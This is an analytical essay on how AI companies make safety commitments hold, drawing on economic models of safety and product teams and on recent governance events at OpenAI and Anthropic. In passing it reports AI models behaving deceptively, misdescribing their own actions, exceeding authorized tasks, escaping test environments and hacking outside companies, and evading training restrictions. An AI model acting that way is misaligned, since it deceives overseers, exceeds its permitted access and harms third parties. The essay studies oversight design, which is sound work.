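The final version of *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) lets the companies invest in both performance and safety. If costs rise with the square of investment and the companies would have invested in both without regulation, there is always some weak minimum safety requirement that backfires, unless investing in one makes investing in the other much more expensive. Requirements that cover both companies can still backfire if they are too weak. The results show what can happen, and Laufer and colleagues warn against reading them as measurements of any actual law.

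### A floor on the product or on a team's own layer

A company could make the same mistake with its own teams. Suppose residual harm is 0.432 when the safety team leads, and executives announce that the product team can't ship anything with residual harm above 0.45. Like the regulator's floor, this limit is looser than what the company already achieves.

The safety team can now turn its layer off. The product team then has to raise its setting from 0.222 to 0.55 to meet the limit, and residual harm rises to 0.45. The safety team's costs fall from 0.444 to 0.360, while the product team's rise from 0.198 to 0.331. Any limit between 0.432 and 0.556 has a similar effect.

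Suppose the executives instead require the product team to keep its layer at 0.222 or above, its current level. The safety team can then tighten without causing the product team to loosen, so it moves from 0.444 to 0.622, and residual harm falls to 0.294. Both teams are better off, with costs of 0.429 and 0.142.

Both rules apply only to the product team, and neither requires more than the company already achieves. The limit on the finished product makes the product team replace whatever the safety team withholds, while the minimum for its own layer keeps it from taking away what the safety team adds. Laufer and colleagues' floor on the specialist is a limit on the finished product, because it applies to that product's safety and not to the specialist's own contribution.

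A release gate that tests only the finished system works like the first rule if one team alone has to fix any failure. Minimum settings for each layer also have a weakness, because a team could meet its minimum and add no protection. In Yang's data, a layer could improve on its own test without stopping anything the other layers had missed.

### Why another model finds no backfire

In Tsoy's model of an AI supplier and several competing businesses, the supplier also invests in safety before its customers do. But in this model, a weak minimum safety requirement for the customers never reduces safety.

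The main reason is that each business customer has a target for total safety and buys whatever the supplier hasn't provided. It has this target because it loses money from accidents and each additional unit of safety data costs it the same as the last. Suppose the target is 10 units. If the supplier provides 4, the customer adds 6, and if the supplier provides 2, it adds 8. A rule that requires a total of 9 changes nothing, because the customer would reach 10 without it.

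In Laufer and colleagues' model, each further step costs the specialist more than the last but brings in the same revenue, so the specialist adds 0.25 however little it receives from the model maker. It makes up for the model maker's neglect only when a regulator forces it to. The weak floor therefore gives the model maker a new guarantee that the specialist will make up the shortfall, which Tsoy's supplier had from the start.

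Another difference is that the companies in Laufer and colleagues' model fix their shares of revenue before anyone invests, while Tsoy's supplier negotiates its fees afterward. Tsoy's supplier can therefore charge more for a safer model that saves its customers work. When a floor is stricter than the customers' own target, they need more safety, and the supplier has a reason to provide at least as much as before because it recovers part of the customers' savings through its fees.

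Tsoy attributes the difference between the models to Laufer and colleagues' squared costs and to the absence of explicit competition and bargaining. The squared costs seem to matter more for weak floors, because the customers' fixed target is enough to make such floors irrelevant.

The model that better fits a pair of safeguard teams depends on their work. Collecting more training examples may cost about the same per example, as Tsoy assumes. Each further move of a filter's threshold usually has a bigger downside as the filter starts to catch doubtful requests, which is closer to what Laufer and colleagues assume. Teams in one company also don't normally charge each other fees, so a safety team that does extra work can't count on the product team to pay for it. For both reasons, the backfire is more of a concern for filters than Tsoy's result would suggest.

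### When the leader does only what others can check

All of these models assume that the follower can see how much safety work the leader has done, and that safety is a single quantity. But a leader may do some work that is easy to document and other work that actually prevents harm. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models an AI vendor and a *deployer*, the organization that buys and uses the vendor's system.

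The vendor moves first, choosing the system's *auditability*, meaning how easily outsiders can check it, and the level of *mitigation*, which directly lowers the chance of harm. The deployer buys the system only if its auditability reaches a required minimum, then decides how closely to monitor it. If harm occurs, a regulator can penalize the vendor only when there is usable evidence. Greater auditability and closer monitoring make such evidence more likely.

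Auditability beyond the minimum costs the vendor money and exposes it to more penalties, so the vendor stops at the minimum. It chooses how much mitigation to do based on the penalties it expects. Burnat and Davidson call it *proxy compliance* when the vendor meets the visible requirement but does less mitigation than would be best for society.

The deployer could limit this by monitoring, but evidence of harm helps only if the deployer can act on it, such as by demanding compensation or leaving. If it has built its work around the vendor's system, leaving is expensive and its threat to leave is weak. It therefore monitors less, and the vendor expects fewer penalties and does less to mitigate harm.

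In Burnat and Davidson's worked example, the chance of harm is 0.6 minus the vendor's mitigation, and the best level of mitigation for society is the full 0.6.

| Setting | Monitoring | Mitigation | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving is expensive, no independent audits | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Leaving is cheaper, no independent audits | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Leaving is cheaper, strong independent audits | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

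Independent audits account for nearly all of the effect in the last row. They expose the vendor to penalties that don't depend on its own records or on the deployer's monitoring. With these numbers, audits less than half as strong would still produce full mitigation, even if leaving remained expensive.

Going first makes this vendor do slightly more mitigation, although its work and the deployer's are substitutes. More mitigation makes harm less likely, so the deployer monitors less and the vendor faces fewer penalties. In the first row, the vendor chooses mitigation of 0.23, compared with about 0.21 if it took monitoring as fixed. This vendor wants its follower to do less, unlike the safety team in the two-team model, which held back so that its follower would do more.

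An AI company could see something similar if one team builds a filter and another relies on it. The first team might have to publish test results and documentation before launch. Its colleagues can easily check that it has done so, but perhaps nobody checks how well the filter handles attacks the tests leave out. The second team may have little reason to investigate if it has no other filter to switch to. Burnat and Davidson's model concerns separate organizations and a regulator that can impose fines, so it may not apply to teams within one company. The closest internal counterpart to an independent audit would be a group outside both teams that can run its own attacks on the filter and has some say over its release.

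## What makes a safety team's commitment hold inside a company

Going first helps a safety team only if the product team believes the safety team's setting will last. The product team often has reason to doubt this, because the executives who let the safety team choose the setting can later overrule the team, cut its budget or move its staff to other work.

A company can break a promise to a safety team without withdrawing it, by turning down the team's requests one at a time. This seems to have happened to OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to safely build AI smarter than people. In July 2023 the company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* recounts that OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the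 team had never received anything close to the promised share.

### Why people go back on promises they meant

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Kydland and Prescott explained why people may be right to doubt even a sincere promise. Suppose a government wants nobody to live on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never build flood defenses there. If people believed the announcement, they would settle elsewhere. But once houses stand on the plain, the government does better to protect them than to let them flood. People foresee this, so they build there. Kydland and Prescott called such a plan *inconsistent* because it stops being the best plan once people have acted on it. They concluded that a government bound by a rule can get better results than one with *discretion*, the freedom to choose case by case.

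The same problem arises in the earlier example of a monitor, where the safety team flags misuse and the product team acts on the flags. If the safety team commits to flagging everything it can (*s* = 1), the product team acts on 60% of the flags. But once the product team has built its part, the safety team's best response is *s* = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68. Cutting back to that level would lower the safety team's loss from 0.640 to 0.589 and the company's from 0.720 to 0.669. An executive therefore has a reason to move some of the safety team's engineers elsewhere, even if the team wants to keep its word.

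A product team that foresees this will prepare for 0.68 by acting on only 47% of the flags. The safety team then gains by cutting back further, to 0.58, and so on until the teams reach the simultaneous-move equilibrium, where they catch 21.8% of misuse instead of 60%. To prevent this, the safety team and the executive would each have to lose more by breaking the promise than the 0.051 that each gains by cutting back. Whether a commitment holds therefore depends on who can undo it and how much they lose by doing so.

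### Formal authority and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. A manager who knows too little to judge a proposal will often follow a better-informed subordinate's recommendation if their interests are close enough. The subordinate then has real authority over a decision that is formally the manager's.

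Suppose an executive has formal authority over launches. The safety team's view decides the outcome when the team knows enough to judge a launch and the executive doesn't. If the executive can judge a share *E* of launches and the team a share *e*, the team effectively decides (1−E)e of them. If the team can judge 90% of launches and the executive 20%, the team decides 72%. If the executive learns enough to judge 60%, the team's share falls to 36%. The team then also has less reason to investigate, because its findings will settle fewer cases. Giving subordinates more real authority therefore encourages them to find things out, but the manager loses some control.

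In Aghion and Tirole's model, subordinates have more real authority when their managers are overloaded or decisions are urgent. That could help a safety team whose test results reach a busy executive first, but it could equally help a product team that supplies most of the facts.

A safety board can't use its authority to refuse a test if nobody brings the test to it, as happened with the joint Deployment Safety Board that Microsoft and OpenAI had for approving major releases. In June 2024 the New York Times reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that in 2022 Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without waiting for the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4. After the article appeared, it acknowledged that some had used an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed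 them beforehand.

### When some discretion is better than a strict rule

Kydland and Prescott's argument for rules is strongest when the people writing them can foresee the circumstances in which they will apply. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2006), Amador, Werning and Angeletos studied a case where those circumstances can't be fully foreseen. A person expects to be tempted to overspend but may also genuinely need the money. If the person can restrict their own later choices, the best restriction always includes a minimum level of saving. Under certain conditions, that minimum is the only restriction needed.

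A safety team can commit to a minimum strictness for its safeguard and adjust it freely above that level. This suits a team that is only ever tempted to loosen the safeguard. A team tempted to make it refuse too much would need a maximum instead.

A company can also change who grants exceptions. Suppose 20 products fail a safety test, but only 16 are dangerous and the other four are safe.

| Who can grant exceptions | Safe products delayed | Dangerous products released |
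|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4 | 0 |
| People with no stake in the launch | 1 | 1 |
| Executives facing a deadline | 0 | 5 |

The strict rule is best if a dangerous release does more than three times as much damage as a needless delay. If it does between a quarter and three times as much, it is better to let people with no stake in the launch grant exceptions. Letting executives decide is best only if it does less than a quarter as much. The right amount of discretion therefore depends on the harm, and a company could reasonably forbid exceptions for biological weapons while allowing them for offensive jokes.

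Discretion can also help a company get information from its teams. In *Adversarial Elicitation*, Iakovlev (2026) models a decision-maker who relies on reports from a better-informed agent. The agent wants the same thing whatever the facts, much as a product team might always want approval. If a fixed rule decides every case, the agent can make its reports uninformative, perhaps by giving the same reassuring answers every time. The decision-maker then cannot guarantee a better result than it could without reports.

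Iakovlev finds that the decision-maker can guarantee a better result by following the rule in most cases and using judgment in a few. When using judgment, the decision-maker interprets the agent's report, which changes what the agent gains from each answer. However, the model sets aside the outcome in which the agent sends the same message regardless of the facts, and no arrangement in the paper can rule that out. Still, the finding gives a reason for a release gate to combine fixed test thresholds with occasional reviews by someone who can go beyond them.

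### Who can undo each device

Companies use several devices to make safety commitments harder to reverse.

| Device | Who can undo it | Main cost of undoing it |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | The company, sometimes with board approval | Public criticism and lost trust |
| Release gate | The executives who run it | Staff who know the test results may object |
| Board committee | The full board, within any legal agreements | Conflict with directors or regulators |
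| Separate reporting line | The chief executive | Usually small |
| Legal duty | Lawmakers | The effort of changing the law, or penalties for breaking it |

### Published safety frameworks

A company that publishes its safety framework has more to lose by breaking a promise, because outsiders can see the breach. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance. Anthropic must publish each new version and log what changed, but nobody outside the company can block a revision. The July 2026 version was the ninth in less than three years.

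The most important revision of Anthropic's policy took effect on February 24, 2026. Anthropic had described the earlier version as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept risks acceptable, which implied that it would pause if those safeguards fell short. The new version dropped that commitment. The chief executive and the board approved the change unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which relays a TIME report.

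Anthropic gave several reasons. The thresholds meant to trigger stricter safeguards had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Governments had acted slowly, and one company might not be able to achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic also argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME, as quoted by Futurism, that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone".

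In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, says he wanted the change partly to remove a source of pressure. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop or slow development. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable judgments as a result.

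Any commitment that depends on a company's own findings has a serious problem, because a penalty large enough to stop executives from breaking a rule also gives them a strong reason not to discover that the rule applies. If the people who judge the danger would also suffer from a pause in the work, a harsher rule could lead to worse information about the danger. Giving the judgment to someone else would help, although that person would need enough access to judge well.

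Karnofsky believes the old policy made Anthropic's models more resistant to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get past safeguards, in a few dangerous subjects. This required work from many departments with different priorities. Engineers had to build classifiers into the product and keep them cheap to run, while others handled complaints about false refusals and requests for exemptions. Because the goal was public and leadership supported it, colleagues pushed back when a team endangered it.

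Publication also made each later change slightly harder. Anthropic had written a report explaining how its safeguards met the required standard, so when someone proposed changing a classifier or granting an exemption, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in the next update. Karnofsky thinks this discouraged changes that increased risk without ruling out any particular one. That effect is close to what a safety team needs from a commitment, though Karnofsky is unsure whether the jailbreak work deserved all the effort it received.

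Williams and Freund assess the revision in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, an AI policy think tank. They worry that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because such a release will attract less scrutiny. They also fear that other companies will weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. But they doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they think admitting this is better than leaving in place a promise the company wouldn't follow. They are partly reassured because Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added regular Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals.

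They object to the replacements because Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They suggest it could promise a minimum level of staffing or investment for those goals, which would directly address the risk that executives quietly deprive a team of resources.

Both sides seem to accept that the pause commitment would probably have failed once it became expensive. Karnofsky doesn't expect any leading AI company to slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. A less prominent revision supports this view. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed a security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, then activated the standard eight days later. Anthropic argued that the dangers in question didn't warrant protection against such insiders. That may be right, but the change made the standard easier to meet just before it applied.

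### Clauses that refer to competitors

Some frameworks state in advance when the company may weaken its safeguards. Anthropic's first policy allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund explain that the second version widened the exception, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection.

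OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* disputes the usual justification for loosening safeguards when a rival's are weaker, which is that one company's strictness achieves little if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. A company can't easily measure a rival's model or be sure that the rival's safeguards are weaker. Some harms, such as those from bad health advice, also grow with the number of users, so a second careless company adds to them. One company's decision to loosen its safeguards could lead many others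 to do the same at once, or standards could slip through a series of changes too small to notice.

These clauses also let a product team argue against a safeguard by pointing to a rival that doesn't use one, without having to show that the safeguard is unnecessary. To resist, the safety team must make a case about the rival's system, which it may not be able to inspect.

Anthropic's current policy reverses the condition. The company starts from lower commitments and promises more if competitors do well. If it has strong evidence that all rivals with comparably advanced models can contain catastrophic risk, it will delay its own models until its protection is at least as good. If it has a clear lead, it promises to make a strong safety case, delaying its models if necessary. If a single rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant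 effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to tell which of these situations it is in.

### Release gates

A release gate has a more immediate effect than a framework because a refusal stops a specific launch. But the executives who can refuse a launch can also approve it, and they make that decision again for every launch.

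OpenAI used its gate in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. It had planned to release the model in October. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes described its own actions inaccurately. It also tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

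When OpenAI paused the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, it held back a model that was less likely to give up on difficult tasks. OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorized behavior, as Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* explains. The company was also about to hold its annual developer conference. Its decision to pause anyway shows that it at least sometimes lets safety tests interfere with its plans.

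This case is weaker evidence that a safety team can prevail over executives who disagree. OpenAI hasn't said whether any senior person wanted to go ahead. The faults were also bad for business, since few customers want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. A harder test would be a model that customers liked but criminals could misuse.

Complete control over a release gate also does not let a safety team prevent harm that happens before release. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that OpenAI's safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during that test. Anthropic's models hacked three companies during testing, also without the monitoring used on public versions. Anthropic's Risk Reports partly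 address this problem, because they must also cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports.

### Board committees

A board committee can make a release gate harder for executives to bypass. In September 2024 OpenAI announced that its Safety and Security Committee would become an independent board committee with authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee would keep its power to halt releases. Executives can't abolish that power alone, and directors who tried to would risk a dispute with both states.

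The board has a smaller role at Anthropic. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve Risk Reports and then share them with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board and the trust must both approve a report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. The trust can demand an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the choice of reviewers. Anthropic must consult the trust when it changes the policy itself, but it doesn't need the trust's approval.

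Directors depend heavily on what managers tell them. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a committee that meets occasionally and gets most of its information from executives has formal authority but little real authority. It needs an independent way to find out what the company is doing, such as outside reviewers or staff who can approach it directly. Neither company appears to have disclosed any case of its board stopping a release that executives wanted.

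### Separate reporting lines

If the head of a safety team reports to the person responsible for launches, that person can settle disagreements without anyone else hearing about them. With a separate reporting line, disagreements go to someone higher up. But a chief executive can change reporting lines quickly, often without announcing it.

OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models, has been through several changes in leadership and structure. OpenAI moved its first head to other work in July 2024 without a public announcement. The next head had quietly left the role by April 2025. A spokesperson then told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work. OpenAI had also brought all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, whose leaders rotate after one-year terms.

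On August 17, 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and given the team's work to senior staff in existing teams. An OpenAI spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and explained that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, points out that the two accounts largely agree that senior staff are responsible for separate subjects, but disagree about whether that arrangement still amounts to a team.

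Constantin's original article argued that no single team now had the whole picture. If so, the change could weaken the safety staff even though nobody lost formal power. A specialist in biological risk might not know that a colleague had just accepted a weaker safeguard against cyberattacks in the same product. But OpenAI's statement makes one person, Jain, responsible for all three subjects. Whether anyone still has the whole picture depends on how much information reaches Jain, which OpenAI hasn't described.

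Control of money matters as much as the reporting line. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, the official investigation recommended that NASA create an independent engineering authority to decide on any exceptions to technical requirements. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and the authority would have no responsibility for the shuttle program's schedule or costs. The program's managers would then be unable to cut the authority's budget to punish it for refusing an exception, a protection the Superalignment team lacked.

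### Legal duties

A safety commitment is harder for a company to abandon when the law requires it. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a developer makes a significant change to its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

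The law strengthens a safety team's argument, because ignoring the framework becomes a legal problem as well as an embarrassment. But the developer writes the framework, so it can avoid future violations by promising less or by putting its more ambitious promises in a different document. Anthropic covers its legal obligations in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so breaking a promise that appears only in its Responsible Scaling Policy might carry no penalty under this law.

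The fines are also small for companies of this size. OpenAI's annual revenue had reached about $40 billion by August 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). At that rate, it takes in $1 million roughly every 13 minutes. The publicity of a lawsuit would probably deter executives more than the fine.

### Whether staff can object safely

All of these devices depend on someone noticing a breach and reporting it. Anthropic lets employees anonymously report possible violations of its policy, promises to protect them from retaliation, and gives the board quarterly updates on the reports. SB 53 also protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers. A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell whether such protection works.

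In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face incident. Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but was given no details and nothing in writing. He wrote that "talking to METR was my job" in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was that he had been warning for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor its AI agents' reasoning.

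Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organizations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. The researchers' letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Wang warned that remaining employees would conclude they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups.

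OpenAI's research leaders gave a different account in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026). They said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and had uncovered a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers' letter described. They denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising concerns, and said the company doesn't fire people for that. They also said OpenAI would remain very forgiving of good-faith mistakes and was finalizing contracts with outside safety assessors.

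OpenAI hasn't published the evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company has legitimate reasons to control sensitive information, such as details that could help an attacker. But whichever account is right, the dismissals could discourage reporting. Employees who don't know what the three did can't know exactly which conversations are safe, and the easiest way to avoid being dismissed themselves is to tell outsiders less. A clear public rule about what staff may share with assessors would reduce that problem without OpenAI having to discuss individual cases.

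### Integrated or separate safety teams

OpenAI has defended spreading safety work through the organization. When it disbanded the Superalignment team in 2024, it told Bloomberg that it was integrating the group more deeply into its research to help meet its safety goals. It described its preparedness work similarly in 2025.

There are good arguments for having the people who build a model also work on its safety. The faults in GPT-6.1 Astra involved a trade-off between persistence and staying within instructions, and the people who train a model are best placed to improve both. Karnofsky's account of jailbreak protection also suggests that safeguards work better when people throughout a company help to build them. A separate team that sees a product only at the end can do little except reject it or ask for a delay.

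Critics think integration leaves too few people free to say no. David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI, left after more than three years and argued that the company fixes problems only after they appear. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* (2026), he wants AI companies to learn from nuclear engineering and aviation, where planners build in redundancy so that no single failure leads to disaster. In a company's structure, that redundancy would be a second body that can refuse a launch after the first has approved it. Williams and Freund suggest one version, in which Anthropic's board would have to approve any model above a certain capability level.

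If OpenAI's leaders are right, integrated safety staff should find problems earlier, when they are easier to fix. Fewer models should fail the release review, and filters should become more accurate, not just stricter. If the critics are right, integrated staff will give way when caution would mean missing a deadline or falling behind a rival. Exceptions to safety rules should cluster around important launches, and a separate body would sometimes refuse products that executives wanted to ship.

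A separate body would have its own problems. Aghion and Tirole's model suggests that it would need to do its own investigations, since product staff who expect a refusal have less reason to share bad news with it. A separate body could also encourage offsetting if product teams started to treat safety as someone else's job.

Recent incidents don't show whether integrated or separate safety teams work better. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra under an integrated structure, which supports its leaders' case for that structure, but there is no sign that the safety staff had to overrule anyone. On September 20, 2026, another OpenAI model got around restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot, although it was supposed to have no internet access. Mint reports that a monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours. Critics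 could blame the delay on the lack of a separate team with the authority to stop the run. OpenAI's leaders could answer that people close to the training were best able to understand the alert.

Axios interviewed more than 20 people familiar with internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic and found researchers and executives split over how fast to develop AI, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks*. After Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised not to speed up training and deployment without enough confidence in safety, and not to yield to commercial or political pressure, but he left open who decides how much confidence is enough.

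The most useful evidence would be a record of launches that safety staff opposed and executives wanted, with the outcome of each. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish one.

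## What each team knows and assumes about the other's layer

Even a setting that nobody can reverse has no effect on a product team that doesn't know about it. The models so far assume that each team knows how strict the other's layer is and how well it works. In a real company, a team may not be able to see the other's current setting or check its test results, or it may assume that the other layer will catch whatever its own misses.

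### When a team can't see the other's setting

In the earlier example with *b* = 0.4, the product team sets its layer at 0.24 when the safety layer is at 0.4. If the safety team loosens its layer to 0.3 without telling anyone, residual harm rises to 0.7 × 0.76 = 0.532. If the product team had known about the change, it would have tightened its layer to 0.28, and harm would have been 0.7 × 0.72 = 0.504.

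Hidden tightening has the opposite effect. If the product team doesn't notice the change, it won't loosen its own layer in response, so the company gets the full improvement. A safety team might keep its improvements quiet for this reason, but it would then give up any advantage from committing first.

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even a slight error in what the follower sees can eliminate that advantage. The earlier example of a monitor, where the safety team flags misuse and the product team acts on the flags, can show why. Suppose each team has only two settings: the one it chose when both teams decided at the same time, and the one it chose when the safety team led.

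| Safety team flags | Product team acts on | Misuse caught | Safety team's costs | Product team's costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 60.0% | 0.640 | 0.240 |
| 100% | 41% | 41.2% | 0.791 | 0.258 |
| 53% | 60% | 31.8% | 0.600 | 0.353 |
| 53% | 41% | 21.8% | 0.680 | 0.335 |

If the product team can see the safety team's setting perfectly, the safety team commits to flagging everything, as before, and the outcome is the one in the first row.

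Suppose the product team relies on a dashboard that shows the wrong setting 1% of the time. If the product team is certain that the safety team flags everything and the dashboard shows 53%, it will conclude that the dashboard is wrong and keep acting on 60% of the flags. The safety team could then cut back to 53% without the product team reacting, and lower its costs to 0.600. The product team can work this out too, so it has no reason to be certain in the first place. The only pair of definite settings that neither team would want to change is 53% for the safety team and 41% for the product team, the same pair they would reach with no dashboard.

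Bagwell's conclusion depends on each player choosing a single setting. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that Bagwell's game also has an equilibrium in *mixed strategies*, in which players choose among their options at random with fixed probabilities. When the error is small, this equilibrium is close to the leader-follower outcome.

In the monitor example, the safety team would flag everything 99% of the time and cut back the other 1%. A dashboard reading of 53% is then equally likely to come from a real cut or a display error, so the product team has reason to take it seriously. About half the time it sees this reading, the product team acts on fewer flags, which is just enough to stop the safety team from cutting back more often. The safety team's average loss is 0.641, almost as low as with a perfect dashboard.

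Randomness in the safety team's settings is more naturally interpreted as the product team's doubt about what those settings are, since no safety team would choose them at random. The product team is never quite sure what the safety team is doing, so the dashboard is worth reading.

Theorists disagree about which equilibrium to expect. Van Damme and Hurkens proposed a theory that selects the mixed one. Schlag and Oechsler, in *Loss of Commitment?*, compared several ways players might learn over time. Only one always led to the leader's preferred outcome, and players typically ended up where they would have been without commitment. Companies usually have more than two teams. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found that with many players a small error can eliminate some leader-follower outcomes, but that in almost all games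 at least one approximately remains.

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested the question on students in Berlin, using a game with the same structure as the monitor example. Leaders chose first, and followers then received a message about that choice. The message was right 100% of the time in one version, 99% in another, and 90% in a third. Each version had 20 leaders, who played five rounds against different followers.

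| Accuracy of the message | Leaders who committed, first round | Leaders who committed, last round |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 99% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 90% | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 90%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

The larger error discouraged leaders from committing at first, but most learned to commit anyway because followers generally believed the message. In the versions with errors, followers acted against a message that the leader had committed in only 16 of 212 cases.

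This is fairly good evidence that a small error doesn't destroy commitment among people who have time to learn. But the students learned the leader's true choice after every round, while a product team may never find out whether the dashboard was right, especially if the misuse that the dashboard missed stays hidden.

An accurate dashboard may also go unread. Morgan and Várdy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, studied games in which a leader moves first and a follower can check the leader's move before responding. They found that in many standard games, if checking takes even a little effort, the players do no better than if the leader's move were invisible. Similarly, a product team that feels sure of the safety team's setting has no reason to check it, and the safety team knows this. In their analysis, commitment regains its value if players are less than perfectly rational. Pelosse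 (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, found that it can also keep its value when the follower chooses how precisely to observe the leader's move. A company can avoid most of the problem by sending the other team an automatic alert whenever a setting changes.

Whether the safety team should commit to its setting first depends on the layers. With the monitor, the share of misuse caught falls from 60% to 21.8% if the safety team can't commit. With two layers that can each block a request, a safety team that commits first holds back, which raises harm from 0.260 to 0.432. The system is safer in that case if the product team can't see the safety team's setting.

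### When a team can't check the other's test results

A team can know how another team's layer is set without knowing how well it works. A safety team may report that its filter catches 95% of attacks, but the product team may not know which attacks the test left out, even if nobody is hiding anything. Sociologists use the term *structural secrecy* for the way dividing work among specialists and reporting it up a hierarchy can keep important information from people who need it.

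The idea comes from research on the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan (1996) found that one of the general causes was that knowledge was scattered among separate groups at NASA. Vaughan also described the *normalization of deviance*, in which an organization gradually accepts breaches of its own safety standards because nothing has gone wrong.

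Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies are prone to the same drift. They attribute it to pressure to ship, treating past success as proof of safety, structural secrecy, and weakened independent oversight. They illustrate these mechanisms with three disasters, some of which resemble the situation of two safeguard teams more closely than others.

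Before the Challenger disaster, engineers had recorded damage to rubber seals called O-rings on earlier flights, but each safe return made the next approval easier. On a call the night before the launch, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol warned that the seals might fail in the cold. NASA managers overruled them, and all seven astronauts died. Barkett and colleagues emphasize that the burden of proof had reversed, so engineers had to prove the launch unsafe to stop it. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, they didn't have enough data to do that. Structural secrecy explains only part of this case, because the managers on the call heard the warning.

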